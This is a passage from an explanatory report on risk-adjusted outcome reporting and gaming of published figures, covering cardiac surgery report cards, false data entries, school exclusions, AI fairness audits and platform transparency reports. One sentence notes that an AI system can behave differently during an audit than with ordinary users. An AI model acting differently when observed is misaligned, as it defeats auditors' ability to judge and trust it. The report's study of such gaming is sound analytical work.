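| Adjusted death rate | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Hospital 3 had the higher raw rate but the lower adjusted rate, because its patients were much sicker.

Adjustment does not remove the effect of chance. An average hospital with 11.2 expected deaths will have 15 or more about one year in six by chance alone. With 8.0 expected deaths, this will happen less than one year in 50, but among 13 average hospitals there is still roughly a one in five chance that at least one will have a result that unusual. Small hospitals are even harder to judge. One new programme had an adjusted death rate of zero after 26 operations, but an average hospital would do equally well more than half the time. Statisticians now often use hierarchical models, which pull each hospital's estimate towards the average, most strongly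 for hospitals with few patients.

Some predictors of death do not belong in the model. A patient who catches pneumonia after surgery is more likely to die, but poor care may have caused the pneumonia, and adjusting for it would hide the poor care. Insurance records often do not show whether a condition began before or after the operation, which is one reason New York and Massachusetts collect clinical data instead. Normand and Shahian also argue against adjusting for race or income. If a hospital's Black patients die more often because the hospital treats them worse, or its immigrant patients die more often because it has no translators, the adjustment would hide the failure, as controls can in mortgage studies. They do accept adjusting for sex, because women tend to have smaller blood vessels that are harder to bypass.

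### Whether publication saved lives

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) provides the main evidence for New York's reports. Hannan and colleagues followed all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without another heart operation at the state's 30 programmes from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. Because patients were recorded as sicker on average over time, the adjusted rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. Hannan and colleagues concluded that collecting and publishing the data had played a significant role in the decline.

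The study had no comparison group, and deaths after bypass surgery were falling across the country. Peterson and colleagues (1998) later compared Medicare patients in New York with those nationwide. Death rates fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, according to *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*, a summary for clinicians. But the only region that matched New York's decline was northern New England, where hospitals shared their results confidentially and published nothing. Ghali and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found a similar decline in Massachusetts, which then had neither public reports nor a statewide programme.

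Later differences in death rates are also hard to attribute to publication alone. Hannan, in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, reports that adjusted death rates among Medicare patients improved significantly more in New Jersey than elsewhere between 1994 and 1999, and that New Jersey was the only region in the study to start a reporting programme in those years. Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes*, found that from 2003 to 2014 patients in Massachusetts had 21% lower odds of death than patients with the same predicted risk in the rest of the country. But Massachusetts already had one of the lowest death rates of any state in 2002, two years before its first report appeared. In Cleveland, where local businesses paid for public reports, deaths fell no faster than in the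 rest of Ohio, according to a study listed in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review.

These results make a good case for measuring adjusted death rates and showing them to hospitals, but a weaker one for publishing them, since confidential programmes did about as well.

Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Good ratings did not bring in more patients. The clearest response came from surgeons with the highest patient death rates, who were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report.

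### The rise in recorded risk

Hannan and colleagues found that the actual death rate fell by 21% between 1989 and 1992, while the adjusted rate fell by 41%. The death rate expected from how ill patients appeared to be must therefore have risen by about 34%. About half of the 41% improvement depends on whether patients really were that much sicker in 1992.

Green and Wintfeld challenged this in their 1995 critique of New York's system, *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*. After New York published its report cards, hospitals recorded several risk factors much more often, and they had an obvious reason to do so. Suppose a hospital like Hospital 13 falsely recorded shock in 20 patients who each had a 2% risk of death. With the Massachusetts weights, this would add 0.8 expected deaths and lower the hospital's adjusted rate from 4.1% to 3.7%, although the same 15 people had died.

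Recorded risk can also rise for innocent reasons. Hospitals had not collected these data before 1989, and staff who are new to a form tend to leave things out. Shahian and colleagues excluded the first year of Massachusetts data because of coding problems, and noted that the early New York reports had similar problems. Patients may also have become sicker, but insurance claims, which the surgical teams did not write for the report cards, suggest otherwise. Average hospital spending in the year before surgery fell by 7% between 1990 and 1994 among older bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania. Past spending is a crude measure of illness, and the years and patients differ from those in Hannan and colleagues' study, but this fall is hard to reconcile with a 34% increase in risk.

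Checking the data made a large difference in Massachusetts, where surgeons and data managers from all the state's programmes reviewed the charts behind the most influential risk factors. In 2004, hospitals reported that 2.2% of bypass patients were in shock, and the review lowered the figure to 1.1%. The reviewers also examined operations that hospitals had labelled "bypass plus other", a category that the public reports leave out. A surgeon who expected a patient to die could keep the death out of the figures by adding a trivial procedure, such as closing a small hole in the heart. Each year from 2007 to 2014, the reviewers moved between 33% and 65% of these cases back into the ordinary bypass category. Some of the errors were probably unintentional, but those distort the ratings too.

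### Why surgeons might refuse patients even when the adjustment is right

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients, each with a 2% risk of death, and two of them die. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1. The surgeon then considers operating on one more patient, whose risk is 20%. Operating would raise the expected deaths to 2.2.

| | Probability | Observed/expected | Adjusted rate, if the state's rate is 2% |
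|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lives | 80% | 2/2.2 = 0.91 | 1.8% |
| Patient dies | 20% | 3/2.2 = 1.36 | 2.7% |

The probability-weighted average of the two ratios is 1, so the adjustment is fair. But a surgeon who fears a bad rating more than she values a good one will still want to refuse, because her rate has a one in five chance of rising sharply.

A surgeon has a stronger reason to turn a patient away if she can see a risk that the model leaves out. Two patients may both have diabetes on the form, though one has a far more severe case. If that patient's true risk is 30% and the model predicts less, the average ratio of actual to predicted deaths rises above 1, so accepting the patient hurts the surgeon's results on average. For the same reason, she benefits on average from accepting patients whose recorded risk overstates their true risk.

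Surgeons have said they respond to these incentives. In a survey in Pennsylvania, which also published surgeons' results, 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. In New York, 62% of heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the previous year because of public reporting. They were also more likely to refuse high-risk bypass patients than equally risky patients with a torn aorta, whose results the state did not publish. American Medical News (2005) reported that almost 80% of cardiologists in another survey agreed that published death rates had influenced their decisions about giving high-risk patients angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery without open surgery. Doctors may have exaggerated the effect in these surveys, since many disliked the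 reports and had reason to blame them.

### What happened to the patients nobody operated on

A study of surgical patients alone can't reveal harm to people who didn't have surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore studied everyone on Medicare who entered hospital with a heart attack, about 1.77 million older patients from 1987 to 1994. Because heart attacks are emergencies, hospitals have little control over which patients arrive, but they can choose whether to operate. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with detailed public reports on bypass surgery, with changes in the other states over the same years. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital in the year before admission.

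After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier on these measures relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. The chance of having bypass surgery within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Bypass surgery did not increase among sicker patients, and they had fewer angioplasties.

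The sicker patients then did worse. Their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose about 2.3 percentage points more than the rate for healthier patients, from a base of 9.4%. Their rate of further heart attacks rose 0.5 points more, from a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Healthier patients gained little from their extra operations.

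Dranove and colleagues also repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and got the earlier researchers' favourable result.

| Effect of the reports on | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within a year | 1.0 to 1.2 points lower | 0.45 points higher (weak evidence) |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | 0.1 to 0.3 points higher | 0.5 points higher |

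The fall in deaths among bypass patients was therefore compatible with no improvement at all in the treatment of heart disease.

The study rests on two states, so anything else that changed there in the early 1990s could have affected the results. A comparison with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey gave the same pattern of surgery and harm, which makes this less likely, but the increase in costs was no longer significant. The harm also looks large for the number of operations that sicker patients lost. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment and took longer to decide, and they did find fewer procedures on the first day after admission. One benefit they found was that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Their data cover at most the first four years of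 reporting, and they warn that hospitals and surgeons might improve over a longer period.

Defenders of the New York reports dispute that high-risk patients lost access. Peterson and colleagues found no evidence in Medicare data that these patients had to leave the state or had less access to surgery, a result that California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* also reported. Critics had pointed to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, which received more high-risk patients from New York after publication, as a sign that New York surgeons were refusing them. Hannan and colleagues had argued that the adjustment protected surgeons who took difficult cases, which may be true on average but would not reassure a surgeon who feared one bad year.

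The later Massachusetts evidence is inconclusive. Shahian and colleagues found that the predicted risk of the state's bypass patients was at least as high as the national average, which is evidence against surgeons widely avoiding high-risk patients. Yet the state's patients were much less likely than the national average to be emergencies or in shock. Part of that difference came from the chart reviews, which other states did not have. Before review, Massachusetts hospitals reported shock slightly more often than the national average in 2004 (2.2% against 1.9%) but far less often by 2014 (0.8% against 2.0%). Surgeons may have been refusing patients in shock, or hospitals may have stopped overstating shock because they knew that reviewers would catch them.

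The most recent review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), associates reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes and lists avoidance of high-risk patients as a possible drawback. It is a narrative review that did not formally grade the studies, so it doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Several changes could give hospitals less reason to avoid high-risk patients. A state could leave the highest-risk patients out of the published rates, although nobody outside the hospital would then see how well it treated them. It could also track patients from their first referral, so that the data would include refusals. Dranove and colleagues favour reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital that refused to operate on a heart attack patient would then still have to count the death if the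 patient died.

### Racial gaps in surgery after publication

Avoidance can also widen racial gaps, even if surgeons have no wish to treat anyone worse. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient both have a predicted 5% risk of death, but a surgeon believes that Black patients with the same records are more likely to die, and puts the second patient's risk at 7%. If she is right, 100 such patients would produce seven deaths against five expected, a ratio of 1.4, and accepting them would worsen her results in the report. She may therefore refuse them, whether or not her belief is correct.

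Werner, Asch and Polsky looked for this effect in *Racial profiling* (2005). They compared how often white patients and Black and Hispanic patients in New York had heart procedures after a heart attack, before and after the state published its first report, and adjusted for differences in patients, hospitals and national trends. The gap in bypass surgery widened significantly in New York immediately after publication but did not change significantly in the comparison states. The gaps in angioplasty and in cardiac catheterisation, a test doctors use to examine the arteries, changed no differently in New York than in those states.

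That contrast is the best evidence for the explanation, because a general decline in minority patients' access to heart care should have affected all three procedures, while the first report covered only bypass surgery. The study does not show what surgeons believed. The gap later returned to about its earlier size, perhaps because surgeons learned that the adjustment protected them better than they had feared, or because other pressures narrowed it.

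Adding race to the model would remove this incentive, but it would also excuse hospitals that gave Black patients worse care. *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, a summary of Werner and Asch's work, describes other options. Reports could include whether each operation was appropriate for the patient, or measure whether doctors followed good practice rather than how many patients died. The state could also show the results only to the doctors concerned, but that would give up public accountability.

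### Applying the method to AI decisions

Published outcomes of AI decisions need a similar adjustment whenever readers compare organisations with different cases. A regulator could use all insurers' decisions to predict each request's chance of denial from the service and the patient's condition, then add up these chances to get each insurer's expected denials. An insurer that denied 400 requests when the average insurer would have denied 500 would have a ratio of actual to expected denials of 0.8.

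A ratio of observed to expected denials would mean less than the same ratio for surgical deaths, because insurers choose whether to deny a request and some denials are correct, while surgeons don't choose whether a patient dies. The expected number would reflect only what other insurers do. Similarly, if every lender refused Black applicants too often, each would have a ratio close to 1, and the comparison would make them all look normal.

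The organisation under scrutiny usually supplies the adjusting variables, so it can also inflate them. An insurer could classify routine requests as complex. A risk score from the insurer's own software would be a particularly bad variable to adjust for, because an error that caused too many denials would also raise the expected number of denials. Reviewers in Massachusetts could check a claim of shock against the patient's chart. Anyone auditing adjusted AI outcomes would need similar access to medical files or proof of income, and enough staff to read a sample of them.

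People turned away before the records begin are harder to count. A report on operations omits patients whom surgeons refused, and mortgage records omit borrowers who gave up after an informal credit check. Dranove and colleagues could detect the shift in surgery only because heart attack patients enter the hospital's records whether or not anyone operates. A lender or insurer could come close to this by counting people from their first enquiry. An employer cannot do so if software decides who sees a job advertisement, because the people who are not shown it never contact the employer.

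## How reported figures are gamed

Surgeons who refuse very ill patients to protect their ratings illustrate a problem that economists and psychologists described long before New York's first report card. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics and added that the pressure to improve a number also distorts the activity it measures. In 1976 he gave the example of school tests, which are a useful sign of achievement under normal teaching but less useful once teachers make high scores their goal.

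Gaming means improving the reported figure without improving the decisions it measures. In a published table, gaming can look identical to an honest mistake or a real improvement.

### Telling gaming from error and improvement

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from Black customers each year and denies 30 in the first year. In the second year, its denial rate falls to about 20%. The lender may have approved more people, or its staff may have persuaded 12 customers to withdraw applications it was about to deny.

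| | Approved | Denied | Withdrawn | Denial rate, leaving out withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Second year, real improvement | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Second year, gaming | 70 | 18 | 12 | 18/88 = 20% |

Counting how many of all the original applicants got a loan shows whether an improvement is real. That number rises to 80 in the case with real improvement and stays at 70 in the other. The comparison should also use applicants with similar finances, since approvals can rise because richer people applied.

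Honest errors should raise the figure about as often as they lower it. If an auditor finds 20 wrong entries and 17 of them make the organisation look better, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided only about one time in 800. But a badly designed form can also push errors in one direction, for example by defaulting to "white" whenever an officer skips the question. So a lopsided pattern is a reason to investigate, but not proof of gaming.

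To establish gaming, an investigator needs evidence that someone made an entry or a choice because of its effect on the figure. If an entry is false, the investigator should ask whether the person knew that and what they gained. For lawful choices, such as which months to include, it helps to know whether the organisation chose before or after it saw the results.

People can alter five parts of a published rate.

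| Part altered | How it changes the figure | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | Some people drop out of their group's rate | Bank of America's false refusals |
| People counted | A whole group falls below the minimum size | American schools under No Child Left Behind |
| Category of outcome | A bad result goes into a category that the report omits | Heart operations in Massachusetts (category of operation) |
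| Time window or threshold | The report covers a favourable period or cut-off | No proven case among the main regimes |
| Underlying record | Events that never happened go in, or real ones stay out | Connecticut traffic stops |

### False refusals at Bank of America

Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants may decline to answer. Between 2016 and late 2020, hundreds of loan officers at Bank of America didn't ask, and falsely recorded that the applicants had declined, according to the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024).

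Bank of America had an early warning in 2013, when an internal audit found that its loan officers were recording "information not provided" for race or ethnicity at a rate of 13%. NAFCU's *CFPB Orders Bank of America to Pay $12 million*, a credit union association's summary of the case, describes that rate as high. A complaint seems to have exposed the practice in 2020. In a statement to the news site PYMNTS, reported in *CFPB Fines Bank of America Over Mortgage Lending Data Submissions*, the bank said that it received one complaint that year, reviewed its records and notified the government, which led to the inquiry.

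In November 2023 the CFPB imposed a $12 million penalty on Bank of America and ordered it to record and audit telephone applications. The agency ended the order on 5 June 2025, after the bank paid the penalty and improved its reporting system, according to the CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A.*

The bank replied that it had collected the data properly in 99% of applications, and that fewer of its applicants withheld their race than the industry average. Both statements could be true without contradicting the CFPB, since 1% of a million applications is 10,000. If the bank's rate of withheld race was below average, nobody would have noticed the problem from its overall figures.

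When a lender falsely records that applicants declined to state their race, the effect on its published denial rates depends on which applicants are affected. Suppose a lender denies 30 of 100 Black applicants and records no race for 20 of the 100. If it denied six of those 20, the published denial rate for Black applicants is 24/80, still 30%. If it denied all 20, the published rate is 10/80, or 12.5%.

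The officers deliberately made false entries, but they may just have wanted to skip an awkward question. The CFPB's finding did not depend on their wanting to hide a racial gap, and the case is weak evidence that anyone was trying to improve the bank's fair-lending figures. Whatever the motive, the false entries would have made those figures less reliable. The CFPB also warned that the share of mortgage applications without demographic data had been rising across the industry since 2019.

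### School groups too small to count

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required American schools to meet yearly targets in reading and mathematics for all their pupils and for separate groups, including racial minorities. If any group missed a target, the whole school was counted as failing. Schools that received federal aid for disadvantaged pupils faced increasingly serious consequences after missing the targets for two years.

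Each state set the minimum size at which a group of pupils counted, with the approval of the federal Education Department. A minimum keeps schools from being judged on a handful of pupils and protects those pupils' privacy. But a larger minimum also generally makes it easier for schools to comply, as Education Week (2006) noted.

California counted a racial group toward a school's target only if it had at least 100 pupils, or at least 50 who made up at least 15% of those tested. If a school tested 600 pupils, 80 of them Black, all 80 could fail and the school could still meet its target for racial groups, because they made up only 13.3% of those tested. If the school had tested 500 pupils, the same 80 would have counted, because they would have made up 16%.

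In April 2006 the Associated Press estimated that schools were leaving out about 1.9 million pupils' scores in this way. Its reporters applied each state's minimum group size to each school's 2003–04 enrolment by race and year group. This method did not count actual test results, but it needed no cooperation from the schools. Olson and Jacobson (2006) reported the shares by race in *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded*.

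| Pupils | Share left out of their racial group's result |
|---|---|
| White | Less than 2% |
| Black and Hispanic | About 10% |
| Asian | More than a third |
| American Indian | Nearly half |

The Associated Press found that 1.9 million scores, about one in 14 or 7%, were not counted in a racial group. An Education Department spokesman answered that about 93% of pupils were counted, which is the same finding. The overall figure does not show how much more often American Indian pupils' scores were left out than white pupils', which was the main complaint.

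The testing reform group FairTest called the affair "a fake controversy" in *Are Students Not Counted?* and objected to articles claiming that the pupils were not counted at all. The objection was correct, because every score counted towards the school's overall result and most schools still had to publish the results of groups below the minimum. The pupils' race was ignored only in deciding whether the school had failed, but that decision was what gave schools a reason to improve the group's results.

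It is harder to say whether the states were gaming the law. Nearly two dozen had persuaded the federal government to let them exclude more pupils, and a civil rights advocate told Olson and Jacobson that states had "gamed the system". A state could reply that small groups had given erratic results. However, concern for reliability does not explain why the minimums differed so much, because results for a group of 30 pupils are no less reliable in Oklahoma than in Maryland. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, Oklahoma let schools exclude groups of up to 52 pupils, which left out one child in five, while Maryland let them exclude only groups of up to five, which left out fewer than one in 100.

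At a hearing in June 2006, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce said that Congress had certainly not intended these exclusions (*No Child Left Behind*, 2006). Margaret Spellings, the education secretary, had already promised to close the loophole.

### Outcome categories, periods and cut-offs

A lender can reduce its reported denials by persuading applicants it would otherwise deny to withdraw, so that their applications are recorded as withdrawn. Black mortgage borrowers have a higher share of incomplete applications, which is consistent with this practice but does not prove it. The best-documented case of recategorisation is in Massachusetts, where hospitals labelled some operations "bypass plus other" and so kept some deaths out of the public rate.

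Choosing which period to report can have a similar effect. Suppose a hiring tool's impact ratio for women in four successive quarters is 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.78. If the number of applicants and the men's selection rate stay the same, the ratio for the year is 0.77, but an employer that reports only the third quarter can publish 0.85. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of New York's hiring audits did not state the period their data covered. Readers of those audits could not tell whether someone had picked a favourable period, though the omission does not show that anyone did.

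Cut-offs offer the same freedom where a rule lets the organisation choose one. New York avoided that by prescribing the median score.

### Invented traffic stops in Connecticut

Connecticut's police must report the race and ethnicity of the drivers they stop, so that a state research group, the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, can look for signs of profiling. In 2018 the State Police discovered that four troopers had invented hundreds of tickets. According to CT Mirror, a local news site, they did it for better assignments, pay rises, promotions and special vehicles. Two of them were suspended, one for ten days and the other for two, and the other two troopers retired.

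The public learned about this from newspapers in 2022. The researchers then checked more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers had submitted from 2014 to 2021 against the court system's separate records. They could not corroborate 25,966 of them, or about 3%, and said in June 2023 that the number of false records might exceed 58,000. These records existed only in the computer system, and no driver received a fake ticket.

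Records that appeared in the profiling database but not in the court system were more likely to describe white drivers, while records missing from the database were more likely to describe Black or Hispanic drivers. Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers, 300 (30%) of whom are Black or Hispanic. If officers invent 50 stops of white drivers and fail to report 50 stops of Black or Hispanic drivers, the database will contain 250 Black or Hispanic drivers out of 1,000, or 25%.

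The state's governor asked a former federal prosecutor, Deirdre Daly, to find out whether the errors were intentional. Her report, published in February 2024, concluded that 74 of the 81 active officers the audit identified were "not likely to have engaged in intentional misconduct", as quoted in CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024). She recommended internal investigations of the other seven. She blamed most of the discrepancies on carelessness, dispatchers' mistakes and faulty equipment, and found no evidence that any officer had tried to skew the racial data.

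The troopers' union called the audit rushed and sloppy. Ken Barone, one of its authors, replied that the researchers had never set out to establish intent and that the police had had months to comment before publication. Daly's findings support both the officers and the audit, since records can be wrong without anyone having lied. But her team did not investigate whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the database, so the report could not rule out the form of misreporting that would most directly hide stops of Black and Hispanic drivers.

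The State Police's two most senior officials left after the audit. By June 2024 the force had examined 16 officers, including the seven Daly had referred, according to *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024), a statement from DESPP, the department that oversees the force. The force had also expanded training, made electronic tickets compulsory and added ticket numbers to its records, which makes them easier to match with court records. In August 2024, state officials said federal investigators had dropped a criminal inquiry, according to Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut’s Fake Traffic Tickets*.

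### Choosing a fair-looking result for an AI system

A developer can make an AI system look fairer than it is without falsifying anything, by running the same audit on several datasets, measures or versions of a model, at little cost, and publishing only the best result. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, but early news coverage said it required companies to prove that their software was free from bias, so a good figure had some value as publicity.

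A developer can make a tool look fairer by choosing which data to report, because results vary between samples. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 36% of women in the long run, a true impact ratio of 0.72. The developer tests it on several samples, each of 100 men and 100 women, and publishes only the best result.

| Separate samples tested | Chance that at least one ratio is 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|
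| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 95% |

The published sample would be genuine and the arithmetic correct, but the result would be misleading because of how many samples the developer left out. Larger samples reduce the problem. With 10,000 people in each group, a tool this unequal would almost never reach 0.8.

Even without sampling error, whether a tool passes can depend on the measure used. A tool that selects 48% of men and 42% of women fails a five-percentage-point limit on the difference between the two rates but passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.88. A tool that selects 10% of men and 7% of women passes the five-point limit but fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.70. A developer who can choose the measure after seeing the results can report a pass for both tools.

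The best evidence on selecting among model versions is about performance, not fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by people's votes on their answers. A few favoured companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best-scoring one. In a simulation of models with an average score of 1,200, testing 20 versions privately raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. Choosing a version by its fairness score would favour lucky results in the same way, but nobody has measured how often companies do this.

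The same model can pass or fail an audit depending on how the computer carries out its calculations. Zhang and Chu (2026) tested this in *Same Model, Different People*, keeping the model, the records and the cut-off fixed. In one test, a language model classified people as employed or not, and the audit allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between the sexes. With precise arithmetic, the model selected 45% of people and failed with a gap of 5.7 points. In a compressed format that many companies use to save computing power, it selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. When Zhang and Chu made the compressed version select as many people as the precise one, it also failed, so the pass depended on selecting more people.

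A developer who ran both versions could publish only the one that passed without saying anything false. However, Zhang and Chu's results are mostly reassuring. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, and changes to the arithmetic alone reversed no verdict in the main, unweighted tests. In an additional analysis that used survey weights, one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just across the limit. At the original cut-offs, every verdict that changed was close enough to the limit for sampling error to matter. These technical choices therefore give a developer much less room to game the figures than the choice of data or measure does.

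Outsiders would struggle to detect selective reporting from the results alone. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) tests this on explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income. Their quality varied more between random runs of the same method than between honest and cherry-picked explanations. The cherry-picked ones often scored near the middle of the normal range, and some were better than average. Group outcome figures may behave differently, but readers likewise can't tell from a published ratio of 0.85 how many other ratios the developer discarded.

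A system can also behave differently during an audit than with ordinary users, a risk that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses.

### What each countermeasure can catch

**Fixed definitions** limit the choice of which people are counted, which outcomes are grouped together, and which period and cut-off apply. A single national minimum group size would have stopped Oklahoma from excluding groups that Maryland counted. For AI, Zhang and Chu propose that auditors declare the groups, statistical tests, weights and computing configurations before they score anything, then report how much the verdict varies across them. But a declaration does not rule out that the developer had already run the audit privately and learned which choices would pass. An auditor can reduce that risk by choosing fresh records after the declaration. Fixed definitions also do not prevent false entries,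 and a poorly chosen definition makes every report misleading in the same way.

**Random record checks** catch false entries and wrong categories. If 3% of an organisation's records are false, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the false records all come from one small office and make up only 0.1% of the total, the chance is about 10%, so auditors should also sample each office separately. Checks can't find events that nobody recorded, and they fail if the file contains the same false entry as the reported data. A loan file at Bank of America could have matched the reported data because both would have listed the applicant as having declined to answer. Only the telephone call could show that the officer never asked, so the order to record and audit calls was sensible.

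**Comparison with independent data** can find both invented and missing records, as it did in Connecticut, but the two sources have to cover the same events. A police stop that ends in a spoken warning leaves no ticket for the courts to process, so an officer could omit it from the profiling database without creating a mismatch. A mismatch doesn't show which source is wrong or why. Many employers and insurers hold the only records of their decisions, so there is nothing to compare them with.

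Reporting how often each group label is missing would expose some false refusals, but an organisation-wide average is too coarse. Bank of America said its average was better than the industry's. Figures for each loan officer would have revealed more. If 13% of applicants really decline to answer, the chance that ten in a row will do so is about 1 in 700 million. This check will miss an officer who guesses an applicant's race instead of leaving it blank, and an officer who knows about the check can space out false refusals to avoid detection.

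**Keeping past reports** lets readers notice when an organisation changes its definitions, its reporting period or the groups it omits. Employers in New York often replaced old audits at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues made permanent copies. They recommend that future laws require the preservation of past audits and a central archive. An archive cannot preserve results that a developer never published, or reveal that an audit used pooled or artificial data unless the report has to describe those data.

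**Penalties for false filing** deter people who know they are lying and think they may be caught. They have less effect on carelessness. The Connecticut General Assembly (2025) considered a bill that would have made it a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, to enter information in a police record without believing it and with intent to mislead a public servant. The bill died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Police And Department Of Correction Data Reporting Requirements* (2025). It might have covered the four troopers who invented tickets, but not the careless errors that Daly thought were far more common.

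Large companies may also treat penalties as a cost of business. In 2019 the CFPB issued an order against Freedom Mortgage, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, after finding that it had intentionally misreported some data for at least four years. The company was still under that order in 2023, when the bureau sued it over alleged widespread errors in its 2020 records, which covered more than 700,000 applications. Penalties for false filing could not have applied to the states that set high minimums for school groups, because the federal government had approved all of those minimums.

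## Transparency reports from online platforms and AI labs

Fixed definitions are one defence against gaming, and the European Union has tried them on a large scale in online platforms' reports on the content they remove. The first reports using its standard templates came out in February 2026. They include error rates for automated moderation, which a few platforms broke down by language. However, the platforms seem to have calculated these rates on such different sets of posts that readers can't use them to rank the platforms. AI labs publish less. Anthropic and OpenAI give totals, such as the number of banned accounts or reports of child abuse, but their main transparency pages do not break these down by users' language, country or any other group.

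### What transparency reports count

Google published the first transparency report in 2010, counting how often governments had asked it for users' data or told it to remove content. In 2018 Facebook and YouTube began publishing counts of what they removed under their own rules, with each company choosing its own categories. A 2017 German law required large social networks to report on complaints about illegal content, and the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, extended reporting duties to platforms across the bloc.

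A typical report now counts five things:

- removals and other restrictions, such as showing a post to fewer people or suspending an account
- government requests for users' data or for action against illegal content
- appeals, in which users contest a decision
- reversals, in which the platform changes its decision
- automated decisions, which software made without a person's review.

These figures mostly count decisions rather than people. If a platform removes 50 posts by one user and one post by each of 50 others, it reports 100 removals, although only 51 users had posts removed.

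### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which quotes both articles, the templates call specifically for accuracy, precision and recall, and for an explanation of how the platform calculated them.

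The largest platforms report twice a year and smaller ones once. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) required the largest to start using its reporting templates in the second half of 2025.

Platforms must also give users a statement of reasons for each restriction and send a copy to a public database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that eight large social media platforms submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. The statements describe the decision and the grounds for it but do not identify the user, so nobody can use them to compare outcomes by ethnicity or religion.

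### Why the error indicators cannot be compared

Suppose software scans 10,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules. It removes 400 posts, 360 of them correctly.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How many removals were correct? | 360/400 | 90% |
| Recall | How many of the rule-breaking posts did the software remove? | 360/500 | 72% |
| Accuracy | How many of all the posts did it treat correctly? | (360 + 9,460)/10,000 | 98.2% |

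Accuracy is high because most posts break no rule and the software left them alone. Software that removed nothing would still be 95% accurate.

Accuracy therefore depends on how many rule-breaking posts were in the set that the platform tested, and readers can work out that share from the three published figures. Let *v* be the share of tested posts that broke the rules, and let *A*, *P* and *R* be accuracy, precision and recall. The software misses *v*(1 − *R*) of the posts and wrongly removes *vR*(1/*P* − 1). Together these errors make up 1 − *A*, so

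*v* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*).

In the example, this correctly gives 0.018/0.36, or 5%. The table applies the formula to the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the platforms' reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Less than 1% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
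| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

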